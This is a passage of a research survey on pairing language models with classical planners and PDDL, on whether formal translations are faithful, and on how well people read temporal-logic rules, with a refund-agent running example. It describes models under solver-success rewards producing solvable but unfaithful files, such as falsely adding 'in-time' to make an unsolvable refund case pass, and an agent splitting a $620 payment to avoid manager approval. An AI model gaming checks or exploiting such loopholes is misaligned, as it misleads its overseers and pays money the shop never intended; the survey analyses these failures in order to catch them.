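These tasks are far larger than PlanBench's. Some Blocksworld problems here had 477 blocks, while PlanBench's have at most five. The lead also varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

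Gemini's written reasoning shows that, despite the random names, it regularly recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. But it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the four it never recognized, which suggests that recognition contributed little to its score.

The classical planners still need far less computing power. They often finish in seconds with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1, an older open model that solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Newer language models have appeared since the study, so 245 is a lower bound on the number of tasks language models can solve.

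The models worked from PDDL files, in which a person had already specified the actions, when each was allowed and what counted as success. The result therefore does not show that prose instructions are enough, because a model that plans well from such files might still misread the shop's four sentences.

### Finding the shortest plan

Any valid plan counted as a success in that comparison. For optimal planning, which requires the lowest-cost plan, Corrêa and colleagues reported that classical planners still had a decisive lead.

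Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, found that Gemini 3 Pro outperformed planners on some Blocksworld tasks. It produced shortest plans for tasks with over 100 target blocks, while LAMA had difficulty at about 25 and an optimal planner solved none within its 60-second limit. In the main series of tasks, however, uncovering each target block and then stacking the targets in order always gives the shortest plan. A short program could follow this method, so a general planner limited to a minute of search is a weak baseline. When Bohnet and colleagues put two target blocks in each tower, so that this method no longer worked, Gemini solved only 10% of the tasks optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

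The stronger result combines both kinds of software. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a heuristic for each domain, a function h(s) that estimates the remaining cost from state s. A search method called A\* uses these estimates to decide which states to explore first. It is certain to return a cheapest plan, if one exists, as long as h never overestimates. Two conditions guarantee this:

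- h(s) = 0 in every goal state.
- h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever an action a with cost c(a) leads from s to s′.

Each action in a plan can then lower the estimate by at most that action's cost, and the estimate ends at zero, so it cannot start above the cost of the whole plan. In the lift domain, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate is 2W + R + F, where W waiting passengers still have to board and leave, R riders have to leave, and the lift has to visit F more floors.

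GPT-5.6 Sol also had to prove both conditions in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. Lean's small proof checker checked each proof, and a separate program rejected any submission that added axioms or skipped a step. The resulting planner solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, the leading optimal planner. In three new domains, which could not have been in the training data, it solved 67 of 270 tasks, compared with 51 for Scorpion.

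The proofs assume certain facts about the starting state, for example that no two blocks stand directly on the same block. LeanPlan tests these assumptions before it searches, and one test exposed an error in the official competition files, which listed a tile as clear while a robot was standing on it. A shop could run similar tests on its task files, for instance to reject a file that doesn't mark a $620 order as `large`.

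The guarantee covers the plans that LeanPlan finds, but not a verdict that no plan exists, which an auditor looking for loopholes needs. Optimality doesn't help either, because an optimal planner may return either "check-identity, get-approval, pay-refund" or "split-payment, check-identity, pay-refund", since both have three steps.

### What formalization still adds

If the language model also has to write the domain file, a planner can still improve its results, but the gain depends heavily on the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs no human help after the initial request. A language model writes the domain and task files, and a planner tries to solve them. Specialized agents then use the error messages to repair the files, for up to four rounds. The table gives success rates on PlanBench,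 in percent.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with PDDL | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics with misleading names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

The gain for GPT-5.4 is probably overstated. By itself it averaged about 28% on these domains, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. Such a result is unlikely, which suggests that something in the set-up lowered GPT-5.4's score. A language model also graded the plans by comparing each with a reference answer, and when it graded the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the success rate in a single domain varied by up to 10 percentage points.

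Formalization can also reduce performance. On hard versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the system lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78% to 20%. It helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash little on scheduling problems, such as finding a free slot in several calendars, which involve satisfying constraints more than ordering actions.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tested plans more dependably by running each one in a simulator. The language model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, received a prose description that named the actions but omitted their preconditions and effects. It solved 74.5% of 106 problems when it planned directly, and 89.6% when it wrote PDDL, consulted a validator and a planner, and revised its files freely. Two earlier systems that also generate PDDL, but follow a more rigid sequence of steps, solved 45.3% and 34.9% with the same model, both below the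 result for direct planning. The new system's advantage was clearest on large problems, since direct planning with step-by-step reasoning failed on every problem with more than 100 objects.

Even so, nine of PDDLCoder's plans satisfied the PDDL it had written and still failed in the simulator.

A planner can also compensate for a language model's small size. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write task files and passed them to Fast Downward. This combination succeeded on 78% of logistics tasks, compared with 56% for Claude 4.6 and 42% for GPT-5.2 planning directly. Jiang and colleagues say that the comparison is not like-for-like. They also count the planner as successful whenever it can solve the generated file, even if the file describes a different task from the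 one requested.

### From competence to independent checking

In 2023, a planner supplied a skill that the language model lacked. That is now a weak reason to formalize the refund policy, because its three actions are trivial compared with the competition tasks and a current model could easily put them in order.

The better reason to combine language models with planners or plan checkers is that a language model can return an invalid plan that looks just like its valid ones, whereas a sound planner that fails returns no plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 competition tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues could tell its invalid plans from its valid ones only because they checked every plan with VAL.

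A second language model could do the checking instead, and GPT-5's direct verdicts on PlanBench plans were right 99.6% of the time. However, those plans were short, and a similar model may have the same weaknesses as the one it checks. A validator's verdict is also easier to audit, because anyone can rerun the check and get the same answer, and both sides of a dispute can inspect the few lines of PDDL at issue.

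The results of Ramani and colleagues suggest that these advantages are largely lost if a language model has to build a new formal version for each plan. The refund agent doesn't need that step because its tool calls already have fixed names and amounts. An ordinary program can convert them into PDDL actions, and the starting facts can come from the shop's database. The language model can then propose any plan, and none of its own text enters the check.

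Questions about the policy as a whole may be harder for language models than questions about a single plan. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to 1,040 questions about planning problems and found that two separate abilities explained them best. The first is judging whether an action is possible and what it changes. The second is judging which situations are reachable. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of two probabilities, one for each ability, so strength in the first cannot make up for weakness in the second.

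Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. Huang and colleagues tested only open models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the largest models may do better. But finding loopholes in the refund policy is a reachability problem, so an exhaustive search by a program is safer.

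## Whether a formal version says what the person meant

A program that searches the refund policy for loopholes can only search the policy's formal version. If whoever wrote that version misread the shop's text, the search may find nothing while the agent makes payments the shop never intended. Every check described so far therefore assumes that the formal version is faithful to what the shop meant. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly by having language models translate planning tasks into PDDL. A smaller body of work on legal texts gives some idea of how well people formalize texts.

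### Four standards for a translation

A translation can meet any of four standards, which get harder to test as the list goes on:

- Parsing: the file follows the grammar of the language.
- Solvability: a planner can find a plan for it.
- Equivalence: it describes the same task as a reference version that an expert trusts.
- Intent: it matches what the person meant.

Suppose a language model translates the shop's text and produces this payment action:

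```
(:action pay-refund
  :parameters (?o - order)
  :precondition (and (requested ?o) (identified ?o) (in-time ?o))
  :effect (and (refunded ?o) (not (requested ?o))))
```

The file parses. For the $620 order, a planner returns "check-identity, pay-refund", and VAL confirms that the plan is valid. But the condition `(imply (large ?o) (approved ?o))` is missing, so no manager sees the request.

Testing for solvability cannot catch this omission. Removing a precondition never invalidates a plan, so every plan that works with the correct file also works with the faulty one, which may even be easier to solve.

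Two correct files can look quite different, so equivalence needs a careful definition. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) calls two planning problems with the same actions equivalent if some renaming gives them the same starting state and the same set of goal states. One modeller might write the refund goal as `refunded`, and another as `refunded` and `identified`. These goals are equivalent because payment requires an identity check and no action deletes `identified`, so any reachable state that contains `refunded` also contains `identified`. To recognise such cases, the researchers' program adds to each goal every fact that holds in all reachable goal states, then compares the two problems as graphs.

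The comparison assumes that both task files share one domain file. It would detect a task file that fails to mark the $620 order as `large`, but not the condition missing from the payment action, because that condition belongs in the domain file.

No program can test intent directly. If the expert who wrote the reference took the $500 limit to apply to each payment, but the person meant it to apply to the total, a translation can be equivalent to the reference and still be wrong about the two payments of $310.

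### What current models achieve

Current models do well at writing task files equivalent to a reference when the task is a classical puzzle and someone else has written the domain file. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave models an English description and a correct domain file and asked for the task file. On about 60 problems from Planetarium, with no worked example in the prompt, 93.2% of GPT-5.5's files and all of Claude Opus 4.7's were equivalent to the reference.

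In 2024, Zuo and colleagues used the same equivalence test and reported that 96.1% of GPT-4o's files parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. Part of that gap came from models repeatedly declaring types for objects in domains that had none, probably because other published versions of the same puzzles do have them. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers disregarded these declarations.

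The two studies used different samples, and Rosa and colleagues allowed up to two rounds of repair. But the repairs explain little of the improvement, since 93.2% of GPT-5.5's first attempts and 96.7% of Opus 4.7's were already equivalent.

The results for PDDL 2.1, an extension that adds durations and numbers, are harder to interpret. Rosa and colleagues had no equivalence test for it, so they used a stricter structural test. The objects, starting facts, goal facts and any quantity to minimise or maximise had to match the reference, but the objects could have different names. The table shows results with one worked example in the prompt. "Accepted" means that the file parsed, fitted the domain and led to a plan that VAL confirmed, and that a language model acting as critic found no mismatch with the description.

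| Model | Planetarium: accepted | Planetarium: equivalent | PDDL 2.1: accepted | PDDL 2.1: same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.3% | 41.7% | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 96.7% | 13.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21.7% |

A structural mismatch is not always an error. Without a worked example, 23% of Opus 4.7's Planetarium files failed the structural test even though all were equivalent to the reference. Some mismatches reflect conventions that a model cannot guess. On problems about depots, logistics and satellites, one worked example raised GPT-5.5's structural matches from 66.7% to 98.3%.

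However, an example made little difference with PDDL 2.1, and Rosa and colleagues also found real faults in that group, such as missing numerical starting values. Anywhere from 21.7% to 100% of Opus 4.7's PDDL 2.1 files could be faithful, depending on how many of the mismatches were harmless.

Acceptance can be misleading when the translator is weak, as with GPT-4.1-mini. About a third of that model's accepted Planetarium files (20.0% of all its files) did not match the reference. The structural and equivalence tests gave the same total on this set, so the mismatches were probably real errors and not differences in form.

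The critic should have caught them, but when the researchers checked 24 of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 13. The critic had accepted three unfaithful files and rejected eight faithful ones. One of the accepted files, for a planetary rover, left out the instruction to minimize recharges. One of the faithful files was rejected for describing a crate as both "clear" and on top of another crate. These descriptions don't conflict, because "clear" in that domain means only that nothing is on top of the crate. The audit covered only GPT-4.1-mini, and newer models may be better critics.

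### What solver feedback rewards

Many systems return a failed file to the language model together with the planner's error message. This makes more files solvable but sometimes changes their meaning. For example, the correct file for a $620 order delivered 45 days ago has no plan, because the shop owes no refund. A language model that treats this failure as a bug can remove it by falsely adding `in-time` to the starting facts. Rosa and colleagues' prompts require a file that is faithful and also "solvable by a planner". That is reasonable for puzzles that all have solutions, but part of the purpose of a refund policy is to rule out some refunds.

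In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) checked on PlanBench whether solvable files still described the original task. With the LLM+P method and GPT-4o, about a fifth of the solvable files did not. They also tested training with solver success as the only reward. This raised the share of tasks with a solvable file from 35.5% to 39.8% but lowered the share with a faithful file from 28.3% to 25.6%. After this training, more than a third of the solvable files described a different task. The most common fault was a weakened goal, and 15% of the unfaithful files had lost a constraint, like the refund file above.

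As a remedy, they trained one model to write the file, predict whether the solver would accept it, and repair it. After that, only 6.4% of the solvable files were unfaithful. This is encouraging but a little puzzling, because the solver still supplied all the training feedback, none of which measured faithfulness directly. The models were small or old, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. But any system that counts a solvable file as a success still rewards solvable files that are unfaithful.

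Machine-checked proofs have the same limit. Language models can now write them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did for LeanPlan, so even a shop might one day prove that its payment software implements the payment action exactly. But if the action lacks the approval condition, the proof will still succeed, and the software will pay $620 without a manager's approval.

### Translating only the goal

Translation is more reliable when there is less to translate. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) studies goal translation for software that tests video games. An expert writes the domain file once per game, and the game supplies the starting state, so the language model only has to turn a tester's request into a PDDL goal or explain why it can't.

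The 90 test goals came from the researchers' colleagues. People with no PDDL experience and no access to the domain files wrote more than half of them. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the terms of the domain files. For example, the shooting game's file has an equivalent for "reduce the gun's total ammo to zero" but not for "hide under a staircase." Six models from mid-2025 each handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly.

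Most of the errors were about whether a goal could be expressed at all. Each model produced a PDDL goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests, which is the more dangerous mistake because the user receives a plan and no warning. An earlier prompt led to many more such errors, which Balyo and colleagues reduced by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible.

These models were older than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and the requests they received were messier than Planetarium's templates. Their scores were still far higher than the structural scores on PDDL 2.1. One reason is that a PDDL expert reviewed every goal that differed from the reference and accepted any correct form. Another is that a goal with one or two facts leaves much less room for error than Rosa and colleagues' PDDL 2.1 problems, which had 23 starting facts on average. If a model gets each fact right with probability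 0.99, and errors are independent, it gets all 23 right with probability 0.99²³ ≈ 0.79.

Even an expert's review may not establish what the person meant. Balyo and colleagues' list of expressible goals includes "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible". A PDDL goal can require the 40,000 resources, but speed has to be expressed in a separate instruction to minimise time, which the prompt did not call for. A correct answer in this test therefore has to leave out the speed requirement. In their audit, Rosa and colleagues judged the rover file unfaithful because of the same kind of omission.

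The refund agent can divide the work the same way, so that the language model only selects the goal that fits the customer's message. The remaining risk is that a customer asks for something the domain file cannot express. If a customer wants only the delivery charge back and the file has no goal for that, the model might select `refunded` for the whole order.

### Choosing a language that is easier to translate into

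The target language can matter more than the choice of model. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) had four language models translate descriptions of 600 tasks into either PDDL 2.1 or constraints for the scheduling program CP-SAT. Each task had 5 to 100 steps, which took different amounts of time and could overlap, as in cooking a meal. On average, 5% of the plans were correct with PDDL and 94% with constraints.

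The reason lies in how each language represents order. The rule that the identity check must finish before the payment starts is a single constraint:

end(check-identity) ≤ start(pay-refund)

In PDDL, the model has to define a fact such as `identified`, make it an effect of the check and a precondition of the payment, and write a goal that forces the payment to happen. If it omits any of these, the planner may still find a plan that ignores the rule. The PDDL files preserved about 10% of the required orderings, compared with 99% for the constraints. The PDDL files also gave the right total duration in 45% of cases, so checking only the duration would have made the translations seem much better than they were.

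The researchers then had the models write a plain list of steps, durations and orderings, which an ordinary program converted into PDDL. Accuracy in this comparison rose from 0.1% to 79.3%. Even a perfect list would have given only 83.9%, because some conversions failed. The models had therefore understood the English quite well, and nearly all the loss in accuracy came from making them write the PDDL themselves.

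This isn't evidence against PDDL in general, because the tasks were scheduling problems, which suit constraints, and the models had to define the actions as well as the task. But an intermediate form of this kind would suit the shop's policy, since a program could generate the PDDL action from a short table of payment conditions.

In another test, the task changed while the plan was under way. When the models updated only the constraints affected by each change, 84.5% of the plans were correct, compared with 46.1% when they rewrote the whole set. A shop that lowers its limit from $500 to $400 should likewise edit that one number rather than have the whole policy translated again.

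*Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) used an intermediate form for office workflows such as booking a business trip. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B translated the descriptions into JSON without omitting or inventing anything, although the problems were easy and a program had generated the text. Kang's planning domain also includes simple clarifying questions, so a plan contains a step such as `ask(username)` when an action needs a value that nobody has supplied.

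That works because a missing value leaves a visible gap in the formal file. But once a model has translated an ambiguous rule using one interpretation, such as applying the $500 limit to each payment, the file is complete and nothing triggers a question from the planner. Rosa et al. and Balyo et al. both leave dialogue with the user to future work.

### How people do at the same job

Translating a text by hand does not guarantee a faithful result either. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) recounts an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act in a logic of obligations and permissions, where some rules can override others. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. About half of their terms matched in meaning, and at most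 10% matched exactly.

The disagreement that would matter in court is probably smaller than these figures, because two coders can divide a provision into different rules and still reach the same verdict in every case, just as two PDDL files can differ in structure and be equivalent.

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models encode ten provisions of EU law as trees of yes-or-no conditions, then compared the trees' verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the nine, matched the conditions that the trees had in common, and a solver listed every combination of answers for which the trees gave different verdicts. Among 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed in at least one case. Even trees that shared most of their conditions could disagree in a great many cases, so checking that two encodings look alike does not show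 that they give the same verdicts.

Some of the disagreements reflect ambiguity in the law. Eight of the models split evenly on whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that infers people's race from their faces for the police. The European Commission's guidelines and a civil-society organisation also read the exception for law enforcement differently. Other disagreements came from plain mistakes. Kimi K2.5 required both conditions in a provision on unfair contract terms where either one is enough.

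Neither study had people and language models encode the same text, so it remains unknown whether people or models translate more faithfully. Both studies suggest that people and models alike produce conflicting translations when a text is unclear, as Borkakoty and colleagues' expert annotators did when they applied Amazon's return policy.

A shop has one advantage over a legislature. The manager who wrote the refund policy can explain what the $500 limit was for, if someone asks. Only a court can give an authoritative reading of a statute, and it does so only for the provisions that come up in a case.

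### Using disagreement as a check

Comparing two independent translations of an instruction can show which questions to ask. In *As You Wish*, Zuzuárregui and Carpin apply this idea to farm robots. One instance of Claude turns a farmer's English description of a job into a mission plan that follows IEEE's task standard 1872.1, a rare published use of that standard. A second instance, which doesn't see the plan, turns the same description into a temporal formula. A program generates sample runs that satisfy the formula, and GPT-5 judges whether they fit the farmer's words. If they do, a model checker tests the plan against the formula. If either check fails, the system rewrites one of the two translations.

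In the experiments, 63 of 70 attempts across 14 missions succeeded. The system detected 16 conflicts and resolved ten. One mission was to take "2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading at each tree, two at each, or two taken between them. GPT-5, which acted as the judge in the tests, rejected the first formula, and Claude wrote another. Because the judge was a model, the farmer would never have learned that the sentence was ambiguous. The system also lets a person judge the sample runs, which would be the better choice for a refund policy.

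The method misses errors that both translations share, which are more likely because the same Claude model produced both. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. A plan and a formula can both represent that request accurately and agree with each other while the robot drives out of the field. The system's temporal logic also lacks the operator "always", the natural way to write "stay inside the field".

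Vernie and Grabmair's method can turn a disagreement into a question for the person who wrote the rule. Let t mean that the order total is over $500, p that the current payment is over $500, and a that a manager has approved. Two translations of the approval rule might permit a payment under these conditions:

- Limit on the order: A = ¬t ∨ a
- Limit on each payment: B = ¬p ∨ a

The two translations give different verdicts exactly when there is no approval and only one of t and p is true. A payment over $500 on an order of $500 or less should not occur, so the only remaining case is a large order with a small payment and no approval. A language model can then describe this case to the manager: "A customer returns two items at $310 each, and the agent refunds them separately. Does the agent need your approval?" The manager can answer without reading any logic, and the answer rules out one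 of the translations.

If both translators had read the limit as applying to each payment, the solver would have found no difference and nobody would have asked. Vernie and Grabmair saw this happen with the provision on unfair terms, where two models made the same mistake about a definition, so the comparison did not reveal it.

The shop's own records can reveal some of these shared errors. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) compares encoded rules with independent records of real outcomes, using the rules that decide which Korean companies count as small or medium-sized. According to the paper, earlier studies tested encoded laws against official calculators, the authorities' own code or other encodings. The shop could make a similar comparison by running last year's refund requests through its formal policy and checking every case where the result differs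 from what the staff did. If the staff had always asked a manager about orders like the one for two $310 items, the comparison would reveal the mistake. If no customer had ever returned such an order, the records couldn't reveal the mistake until one did.

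## Whether people can read and check formal instructions

Someone who knows what the shop meant has to read the formal version to catch the mistakes that past refunds don't reveal. A team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can do this, and more than half of the answers were wrong. Researchers in formal methods often assume that people can, because every symbol in a formula has a defined meaning.

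### The capture-the-flag experiment

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to judge rules for robots in a simple game of capture the flag. The participants came from a volunteer pool and from formal methods research groups. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numbers and time limits to the operators of LTL, as in "from step 3 to step 10, always stay left of column 5".

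For each question, participants saw a map and a rule that restricted where the blue team could move. Blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding its stationary opponents. Participants chose one of three answers: every route that obeys the rule wins, no route can obey it, or some route obeys it and loses. Each person answered 30 questions drawn at random from a set of 60 and earned more for each correct answer.

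On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. But the rule was valid in half of the 60 cases, so someone who always answered "every route wins" would have scored about 50%.

Each rule appeared as a raw formula, as indented English with one condition per line, or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format had no detectable effect on their accuracy, and neither did the length or nesting of the rules. However, the longest rule had only 49 symbols, and Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

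Participants were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but the reverse was true for rules that permitted a losing route. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning route. A manager who read the refund policy this way would imagine the plan "check identity, get approval, pay", see that it works, and accept the file. To find the loophole, the manager would have to look for a bad plan, such as one that starts with `split-payment`.

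Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28, where 1 is perfect). The thirteen participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so an organization that hires an expert to approve its formulas can't treat the expert's confidence as evidence that the expert is right. Siu and colleagues point out that experts rarely check specifications by hand, and that experience in auditing, which involves looking for ways to break rules, might be better preparation.

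They also searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 for papers claiming that temporal logic makes a system interpretable, explainable or transparent, and found 25. Three of them cited research on people to support the claim. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

Siu and colleagues review older experiments in which Rick Vinter found that even computer scientists trained in Z, a language for specifying software, fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification mentioned things from the real world. Readers could easily make the same mistake with the refund file. Anyone who has worked in a shop knows what an approval is, so they may not notice that the action `get-approval` leaves out the manager's answer.

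### Practice and feedback

Most managers could do an hour of guided practice, though not three years of training. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether such practice would help. They gave 55 people ten rules each for a similar game, in which a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps and keep its distance from opponents. The rules used words such as "always" and "eventually" instead of symbols for those terms, but they were longer than before, at 43 to 97 symbols. Participants only had to say whether each rule was valid or invalid.

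A control group answered without having to draw routes. Two other groups had to draw three routes that obeyed the rule and won before answering "valid", or one route that obeyed the rule and lost before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program also rejected any route that broke the rule.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
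| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, after the researchers excluded eight people who gave up. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so this is not a large improvement on the earlier 45%.

Drawing routes may have failed to help because it let people collect examples that confirmed their first impression. When a rule was invalid, people had drawn routes properly more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. Many who answered wrongly had understood the rule well enough to follow it but did not see how the robot could still lose. One participant's better method was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. The equivalent for the shop is to ask how an agent determined to pay $620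 without a manager might do it.

In this experiment, unlike the first, accuracy did not differ detectably between valid and invalid rules, so it is less certain that people tend to accept faulty rules than that their accuracy is low. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose work involves finding such cases, or having software search for the cases and show them to people.

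### How people misread "until"

Another research project began with a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake. The speaker missed it, as did audience members who knew the logic, but two people noticed and went on to study such errors systematically. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students in a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL before, asking them to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

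| Group | Errors in reading a formula | Errors in writing one |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 (class of 57) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

The operator "until" caused much of the difficulty in reading formulas. About half of the 2021 class, and nine of the eleven students in 2022, thought "x until y" could hold even if y never happens, as it can with the weak operator W. A manager with this misconception would sign off on (¬pay) U approve, but the shop would at least discover the mistake quickly, because the checker would flag its $40 refunds.

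Other participants believed x must become false when y becomes true in x U y. On that reading, (¬pay) U approve requires the agent to pay at the moment of approval, so a manager might reject a formula for a fault it doesn't have.

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out an "always", and this one can go unnoticed. The rule that every request gets an answer is

always (request → eventually answer)

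Without the "always", a checker tests the rule only at the first position in the record. If the record opens with the customer logging in, that position contains no request, so the rule passes even if the shop never answers a request.

These results support having software write the formulas and people read them, since people made about half as many errors reading as writing. But translating one short formula into English is easier than the task in the Lincoln Laboratory experiments, where people had to consider everything a rule permits.

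Judging a single trace is easier still. Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. One of the misconceptions appeared in about 12% of the 2021 class's answers (64 of 513) and in 4 of the researchers' 116 answers. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers, they found signs that people found it harder to recognise a violation than a match, much as in their own experiment.

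### What remains unknown about prose

The experiments don't support keeping the shop's policy in plain English, because none of them asked people to find the faults in an ordinary prose policy. The indented English in the first experiment was a word-for-word rendering of a formula.

That format didn't help, which suggests that symbols were not the main difficulty. People had to think of every route a rule allowed, and they would have to do the same with prose. To tell whether the shop's four sentences rule out an unapproved refund of $620, for example, a reader has to think of the two payments of $310. Expert annotators disagreed about Amazon's return policy, which shows that prose is hard to apply consistently, but they were deciding cases, so their results can't be compared with the 45% or the 65%.

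The experiments may also make formal rules look less readable than they need to be, because Hurley and colleagues deliberately wrote every rule in grid coordinates. They explain that a rule such as "eventually reach the goal, and always stay more than two squares from an opponent" would have made the task trivial. But a designer of real instructions would choose that kind of vocabulary. The refund file uses facts called `large` and `approved`, which a manager can understand without working out coordinates, although Vinter's results suggest that familiar names can also mislead.

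Temporal logic is probably harder to read than a workflow diagram or a task tree. The participants had also learned the game only minutes earlier, whereas a manager already knows how refunds work. The Lincoln Laboratory results suggest that defined symbols alone don't enable people to spot a faulty rule. It is still unclear whether people would do better or worse with prose, and by how much.

### Diagrams and hierarchies

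An experiment could settle the question by giving comparable groups of managers the same policy, with the same faults, as prose, a formula or a diagram. Research on business processes has come closer to this design. *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions* (Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues, 2012) compared how well university students interpreted processes in BPMN and in a written notation.

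The best format for an auditor may depend on the task. Ritchi, Jans and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of business process representation on performance of different task types*, cite earlier work that credits diagrams with some advantages over text but suggests that combining the two might be better than using either alone. They also cite an experiment on database diagrams that distinguished between searching for an item, recognising it and drawing inferences from it. In the BPMN refund process, the diagram makes it easy to search for the manager's decision. An auditor has to infer whether a badly merged pair of branches pays the customer twice, and may miss the error because the diagram can still look reasonable.

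Diagrams can also mislead people who know a similar notation. In Declare, an arrow between two activities represents a constraint on their order, but a reader used to BPMN may take it to mean "do this next".

Some evidence suggests that breaking a long formula into levels helps people understand it. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, Luo and Liu (2024) give the example of a task in which robots deliver item a first, then items b and c in either order. In ordinary temporal logic, this is one formula with six nested uses of "eventually". In their hierarchical version, three short formulas describe one delivery each, and a fourth gives the order of the deliveries. In their user study, people understood complex tasks more easily in this form.

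The refund methods in HDDL have a similar structure, so the result is mildly encouraging for task trees. But readers can misread the hierarchy. Luo and Liu warn that, in their language, inserting the lower formulas into the top one does not recover the full meaning. The levels are satisfied from the bottom up, and the outcome can depend on which robot is working on which formula.

### Rules translated back into English

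Most managers will never read temporal logic, however it is laid out. *VeriPlan* (2025) presents a planning tool that hides the formulas. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as cooking a dinner for guests with different diets. A language model extracts the rules, fits each to a temporal logic template, and shows it to the user in English. The user ticks the rules that are right and asks for new versions of the others. A model checker then tests a plan against the ticked rules. If the plan fails, the language model revises it, for up to three rounds.

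Twelve people tried the full tool and three reduced versions. They rated the full tool higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction than the version in which they could not review the rules. All twelve said reviewing and adjusting rules gave them a sense of control. In the version without that step, five gave up after at most two attempts because the tool had got their rules wrong and they could not correct them.

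So people notice some misunderstandings when the rules are in English and concern their own plans. However, the study measured ratings and opinions. The researchers didn't plant errors and count how many the participants caught, so a high rating could also come from people who approved faulty rules and felt in control.

A correct English sentence can also accompany a wrong formula. Among *VeriPlan*'s templates is the rule that meatballs cannot be cooked until someone has mixed the ingredients. Its formula is

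always ((¬brown) U mix)

The "always" makes the condition apply afresh at every step, so the cook may brown the meatballs only at a step when someone is also mixing. The refund version, always ((¬pay) U approve), would reject the correct sequence "identity, approval, payment", because the payment and the approval happen at different steps. A manager who saw only "no payment until approval" could reasonably accept the formula.

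The shop can reduce this risk by having an ordinary program produce the English from the formula, with one fixed sentence for each template. Someone who knows the logic would need to check the templates only once, and managers would only have to check how the shop filled them in.

### Reviewing a single plan

A person can also review each plan before the agent carries it out. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Some plans came from the classical planner Fast Downward and others from GPT-4o, but all appeared in the same plain English. Each person judged two plans from each of four set-ups.

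| Set-up | Share of plans that were correct | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Classical planner | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, with an explanation | 50% | 88% |
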